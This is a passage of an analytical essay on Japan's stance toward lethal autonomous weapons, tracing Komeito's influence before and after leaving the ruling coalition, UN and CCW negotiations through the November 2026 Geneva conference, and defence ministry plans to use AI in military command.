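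In December 2023, Japan voted for the General Assembly resolution that asked the UN secretary-general for a report on LAWS. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. Every G7 country, including the United States, supported the resolution, so Japan did not break with its ally.

### Industry, manpower and the alliance

Akimoto offers three explanations for Japan's reluctance to accept a treaty: civilian industry, a shortage of military personnel and the alliance with the United States. Government statements directly support the industrial explanation. In 2016 the government told the CCW that technologies usable in LAWS were closely related to those under development for civilian use. The Foreign Ministry worried that legal rules might damage Japan's competitiveness in robotics and AI. It repeated the concern in 2019, warning of a "chilling effect" on research.

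This is a reason to draft a treaty carefully rather than to refuse one. Japan belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans weapons that can be made from ordinary industrial chemicals, and it still has a chemical industry. The government itself drew a similar distinction in 2024, saying that the talks should deal with weapon systems, not particular technologies. A ban on that basis would still let a robotics company sell a warehouse the same software that a banned weapon might use.

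Japan's shortage of personnel explains its interest in military AI better than it explains its view of a ban. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, argued that a shrinking population made AI-equipped defences necessary, and that they would let the Self-Defense Forces operate with less fear of death. In March 2019, Kono similarly called AI-equipped arms useful to a country with a declining population, Japan Press Weekly reported. But a drone that patrols by itself and waits for permission to fire also saves manpower, so Japan could accept a narrow ban on weapons without human involvement and still have all the labour-saving equipment it says it wants.

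In 2019, Akimoto inferred that American policy would shape Japan's through the alliance, because the United States was investing heavily in military AI to keep ahead of China and Russia, and Japan was reportedly developing military drones with the United States and Israel. The joint articles of 2023 make this explanation much stronger. It is still incomplete, because Japan joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions although the United States joined neither. The alliance makes it harder for Japan to join a treaty on LAWS but does not rule it out.

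If Akimoto were right that legal prohibition had cross-party support in the Diet, Japan's ministries would have been resisting the wishes of legislators in both governing parties. But Komeito asked Kono for a declaration rather than a treaty, which gave the ministries little to resist and ministers no reason to fight their own officials.

### Military AI that Komeito accepted

In December 2018, three months before Komeito's visit to Kono, the cabinet, which included a Komeito minister, adopted defence guidelines that promised investment in AI-related equipment and described it as a possible game changer. Komeito could support this investment and oppose LAWS without contradiction, but the investment shows that the party's campaign left out much of the military use of AI.

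The same limits were visible in April 2025, when a lower house committee considered a bill to promote AI research and use. The bill described AI as an important technology for security. Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist legislator, argued that Japan should ban all military use of AI. Komeito voted for the bill with the LDP and two opposition parties, while the Communists and the small left-wing party Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025).

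The vote is weak evidence that Komeito favoured military AI, because the bill dealt with AI in general and the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the main opposition party, also supported it. Shiokawa's example is more informative. In December 2023 Japan and the United States had agreed to research AI for drones that would fly alongside Japan's next-generation fighter. Komeito delayed exports of that fighter a few months later, but the conditions reported from the dispute covered who could buy it and how the cabinet would approve each sale, not how autonomous its drones could be. In the committee, a defence official told Shiokawa that the ministry had not yet determined what the drone would be able to do.

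The science and technology minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied to Shiokawa that the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa said that distinguishing between fully and semi-autonomous weapons was not enough, and that Japan should renounce military AI entirely. Komeito's position was much closer to Kiuchi's, as its Peacebuilding Vision confirmed three weeks after the vote.

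## Has Komeito's departure from the coalition changed Japan's position?

Japan's position in the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons has apparently not changed since Komeito left the coalition in October 2025. Its diplomats still ask for much the same effective rules, agreed by consensus within the CCW. The change is clearer at home, where the defence ministry now plans to use AI in commanding the Self-Defense Forces and Komeito no longer takes part in the ruling-party talks that review such plans.

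### Komeito's year in opposition

Komeito left the coalition over political funding, not weapons. After a scandal over unreported party funds, it wanted limits on political donations by companies and organisations, which the LDP refused to accept. On 10 October 2025 Komeito's leader, Tetsuo Saito, told Sanae Takaichi, the LDP's new president, that the coalition was over. Ten days later the LDP signed an agreement with the Japan Innovation Party, a conservative party from Osaka, and on 21 October the Diet elected Takaichi prime minister.

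The new coalition partner wants a stronger military. The two parties agreed to revise Japan's three main security documents early and to scrap the rule that limited most exports of finished defence equipment to five non-combat uses, such as rescue and minesweeping. Komeito had been much more cautious about arms exports.

In January 2026 Komeito's lower house members joined those of the Constitutional Democratic Party in a new party, the Centrist Reform Alliance (CRA). Komeito's upper house members stayed in Komeito under a new leader, Toshiko Takeya. The CRA lost heavily in a snap election in February, when the LDP alone won more than two thirds of the lower house. The defeat stalled talks on a full merger, and the parties shelved the plan in August, according to Japan Today's *Japan opposition party Komeito selects new leader after merger talks collapse*. The CRA split in September, and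 28 lower house members returned to Komeito on the 24th. Komeito then chose one of them, Mitsunari Okamoto, who had been the CRA's policy chief, as its leader. Okamoto was a parliamentary vice-minister at the Foreign Ministry during the coalition years, so he should know how Japan prepares its positions for the talks in Geneva.

Komeito now has 49 seats, 28 of the 465 in the lower house and 21 of the 248 in the upper house. That is enough to introduce a bill in either house on its own. Any member can also send a written question to the cabinet, which normally has to answer within seven days. The party's votes matter most in the upper house, where the LDP and the Japan Innovation Party held slightly less than half the seats when they formed their coalition. But the lower house can pass most bills over the upper house's objection with a two-thirds majority, which the LDP has. For treaties,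 the constitution lets the lower house override the upper house with an ordinary majority. Komeito therefore could not make the government negotiate a protocol on LAWS or stop it from ratifying one.

Neither Komeito nor the CRA seems to have emphasized LAWS since the exit. When Komeito's Shinichi Isa questioned Takaichi in the lower house budget committee on 14 October 2026, he raised the rule against allowing nuclear weapons into Japan, 日本時事新聞 reported. Isa argued that no prime minister or cabinet could simply overturn the non-nuclear principles. Takaichi replied that the government upheld them as a policy but could consider how to word them. Because that rule was in doubt, Komeito had good reason to give nuclear weapons priority over LAWS.

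### The same request in Geneva and New York

Japan's first statement after Komeito's exit came too soon to show much about whether its position had changed. On 24 October 2025, three days after Takaichi took office, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that the GGE "remains the most appropriate venue" for work on LAWS (Ichikawa, 2025). In a working paper the following month, Japan (2025) promised to spare no effort in forming "effective rules", the phrase it had used in 2024 to explain why it did not insist on binding rules.

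By September 2026 Takaichi had been in office for almost a year, long enough to change the instructions to Japan's diplomats. Speaking to the committee preparing for the CCW's November conference, Ichikawa (2026) called for norms that were "both universal and effective" and for "rules that can command consensus". She praised the report the GGE had just adopted and asked for substantive discussions to continue within the CCW, but did not ask for a treaty.

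Japan saw the GGE's progress as a reason to continue the GGE, but the ICRC had argued before the report's adoption that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the November conference "the clearest path available" towards binding rules in a joint appeal on 25 August.

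These three texts do not repeat Japan's 2024 call to prohibit weapons that operate without any human involvement. The omission is more likely due to limited space than to a quiet retreat, since the texts also cover landmines, explosive weapons in towns and unpaid contributions to the CCW's budget, and leave only a few lines for LAWS. In November 2026, the defence ministry restated Japan's own promise not to develop such weapons.

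In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), and by March 2026 there were 70. Japan does not appear to have been among them, and nothing it said in the following months resembles that pledge. But Komeito was still in government when the 42 states made their declaration, so its presence had not been enough to get Japan to join.

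The votes at the United Nations also show no break. The First Committee has voted every autumn since 2023 on a resolution about LAWS.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against | Japan's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Not against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Not against |
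| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Not against |

"Not against" means that Japan is not on the lists of opponents, which don't show whether it voted yes or abstained. Japan probably voted for all four resolutions, since it supported the first and its later statements welcomed the GGE's work.

The United States supported the resolution in 2023 and opposed it in 2025 and 2026. Japan did not follow, although Takaichi's government is close to Washington and no longer had to consider Komeito's view. This suggests that Komeito's exit did not free the government to take a harder line, but the evidence is modest because the resolutions demand little. Even a government that wants a non-binding instrument could vote for the 2026 call to negotiate one.

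### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the GGE should do next. The United States and a group of seven states had submitted opposite plans. The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A third proposal, in the conference's own papers, also aimed at a protocol but allowed an extra year. 日本時事新聞 compared them with the outcome:

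| Plan | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW members | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

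The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In response to the call for more talks, the seven states said they wanted negotiators to settle the remaining disagreements while drafting, instead of repeating the same discussion.

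Russia, like the United States, was an obstacle. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands for fear of leaving with nothing.

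日本時事新聞, citing the adopted version published by the UN disarmament office, reports that under the final document the GGE must write an instrument explaining how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should carry it out. The GGE must also recommend whether that instrument should become a binding protocol. The group will start on 1 March 2027 and will still work by consensus.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are fair. The GGE previously had to identify elements of an instrument, and now it has to write one. But states have postponed the argument over its legal force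 until 2028, when a single objection could again prevent a protocol.

Japan took part in the conference, but 日本時事新聞 searched the published documents and could not confirm that it made a statement. The best available evidence of Japan's position is second-hand. Stanciuc reported that two anonymous EU diplomats told Politico that Japan had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Britain, South Korea, Turkey and Israel. The account may exaggerate how actively Japan resisted, because the diplomats were anonymous and some EU governments wanted more than they got. But it is consistent with what Japan had said in September. Japan had also written the 2023 draft articles with the United States, Britain and South Korea while Komeito was in the coalition.

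The outcome suited Japan well. Ichikawa had asked for the GGE to build on its achievements within the CCW, and the conference decided roughly that. Japan did not have to block anything, because Russian and American objections were enough. If Japan had fully supported the seven states, they would have gained the backing of a major American ally but faced the same veto.

日本時事新聞 defends the government's caution but wants it to tell the public before March whether it still holds its 2024 position and which countries it thinks must join. This demand is reasonable because, since 2024, the GGE has agreed on the elements of an instrument and the United States has said it prefers a non-binding one, so the phrase "effective rules" no longer explains much about Japan's position.

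### AI in the chain of command

Takaichi's government plans to finish revising the three security documents by the end of 2026, and AI will have a larger role in them. According to 看看新闻KNEWS's *日本拟为自卫队引入国产AI "主权化"背后藏野心* (2026), the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported in August that the government was considering building the Self-Defense Forces' central command system around Japanese-made AI, with some foreign technology, and that the revised documents would cover the use of AI in command.

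A week later Kyodo reported that the defence ministry was studying the use of American AI for military command. The software would help commanders analyse a battle, choose targets and issue orders to units, according to 北京日报's *日本自卫队指挥体系或引入美国AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the Kyodo report. The Communist newspaper *Akahata* linked the plan to Japan's ability to strike bases in other countries. The reports differ on whose software Japan would use, but in each of them it would help run military operations.

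Software of this kind is not a lethal autonomous weapon system if an officer approves each strike. The distinction is harder to apply if the same system selects the target and passes the order to a unit, particularly when it is designed for speed and the officer has only seconds to object.

On 27 November the defence ministry published its Defense AI Vision, a new guideline on military AI. In its 2024 policy, the ministry had told staff to identify a problem and then use AI to overcome it. *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか 新指針ににじむ人口減少と予算への危機感* (小島, 2026) explains that under the new guideline, AI should change how Japan exercises its defence power. The ministry also wants Japanese and American systems to work together in decision support, while Japan keeps its own power to decide. It repeated Japan's promise on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

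*Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the ministry promises in the guideline that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", but the ministry did not specify which humans. In an upper house committee on 1 December, the Communist legislator Taku Yamazoe asked who would be responsible if AI led to a wrong order. A ministry official replied that the ministry would continue to study the matter, *Akahata* reported. This is a serious gap, because Japan's own case against fully autonomous weapons rests partly on the difficulty of identifying a responsible commander. The GGE's September report, which Japan praised, also calls for states to guard against people relying too heavily on a machine's judgment.

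Yamazoe gave the example of the Maven Smart System, a command system from the American company Palantir that the United States used in attacking Iran. The ministry's briefing material had praised the system for enabling rapid strikes. Yamazoe cited reports that over-reliance on it had led to the mistaken bombing of a school, and asked whether the ministry was ignoring that danger. He also objected to the ministry crediting AI with helping to locate senior Iranian officials for assassination. The head of the ministry's defence policy bureau replied that it was not judging whether the attack was legal.

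*Akahata* is a party newspaper reporting on its own legislator, so it gives Yamazoe's argument much more space than the ministry's. The answers it quotes came from officials rather than ministers. Yamazoe also urged Japan to lead the way to binding rules on LAWS, but the article includes no reply to this. In 2018, Komeito's Kiyohiko Toyama was the legislator asking ministers about LAWS.

Japan was already planning unmanned weapons before Komeito left the coalition. In August 2025, the defence ministry requested money for SHIELD, a plan to defend Japan's coasts with large numbers of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines. Takaichi's cabinet approved about 100 billion yen for it in December. An unmanned boat can wait for a person's order to fire, so the plan does not break Japan's promise on lethal autonomous weapons. But an operator who controls many craft at once will have less time to consider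 each attack.

### Would a Komeito minister have made a difference?

Komeito's departure seems unlikely to have changed Japan's diplomatic position. Komeito was in government when Japan adopted the phrase "effective rules", when it wrote joint proposals with the United States and when 42 other states announced that they were ready to negotiate. The Foreign Ministry's preference for consensus and the American alliance both predate Takaichi. Komeito never made a treaty on LAWS a condition of staying in the coalition, and its 2025 Peacebuilding Vision asked the government to seek a consensus in the GGE, as Ichikawa later did.

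It is still possible that Japan would have changed its position if Komeito had stayed in the coalition. The number of states ready to negotiate rose by 28 in six months, and a Komeito minister might have asked why Japan was not among them. Komeito had delivered its Vision only five months before it left, so the coalition had little time to act on it. But the party would have had to press harder than it did in 2019, and for something more definite.

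The exit could matter more for command software. The ruling parties discuss the security documents among themselves, and Komeito had leverage in those talks. In the Vision, it asked for international discussion of rules for software that helps commanders choose targets, the kind the ministry now wants to buy. Within the coalition, it could have demanded that an officer check every target, or that the ministry settle who is responsible before buying the system. The Japan Innovation Party has less reason to ask for such conditions, since it joined the government on a promise to strengthen defence quickly.

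Komeito's history suggests that it would have accepted the system with conditions. It took part in the last revision of the security documents, in 2022, and agreed that Japan should be able to strike bases abroad. AI may now help to direct those strikes. During the 2022 talks, Komeito reportedly persuaded the LDP to soften the description of China. A similar compromise over AI might have given Japan stricter rules for human approval, but it would probably not have kept AI out of the command system.
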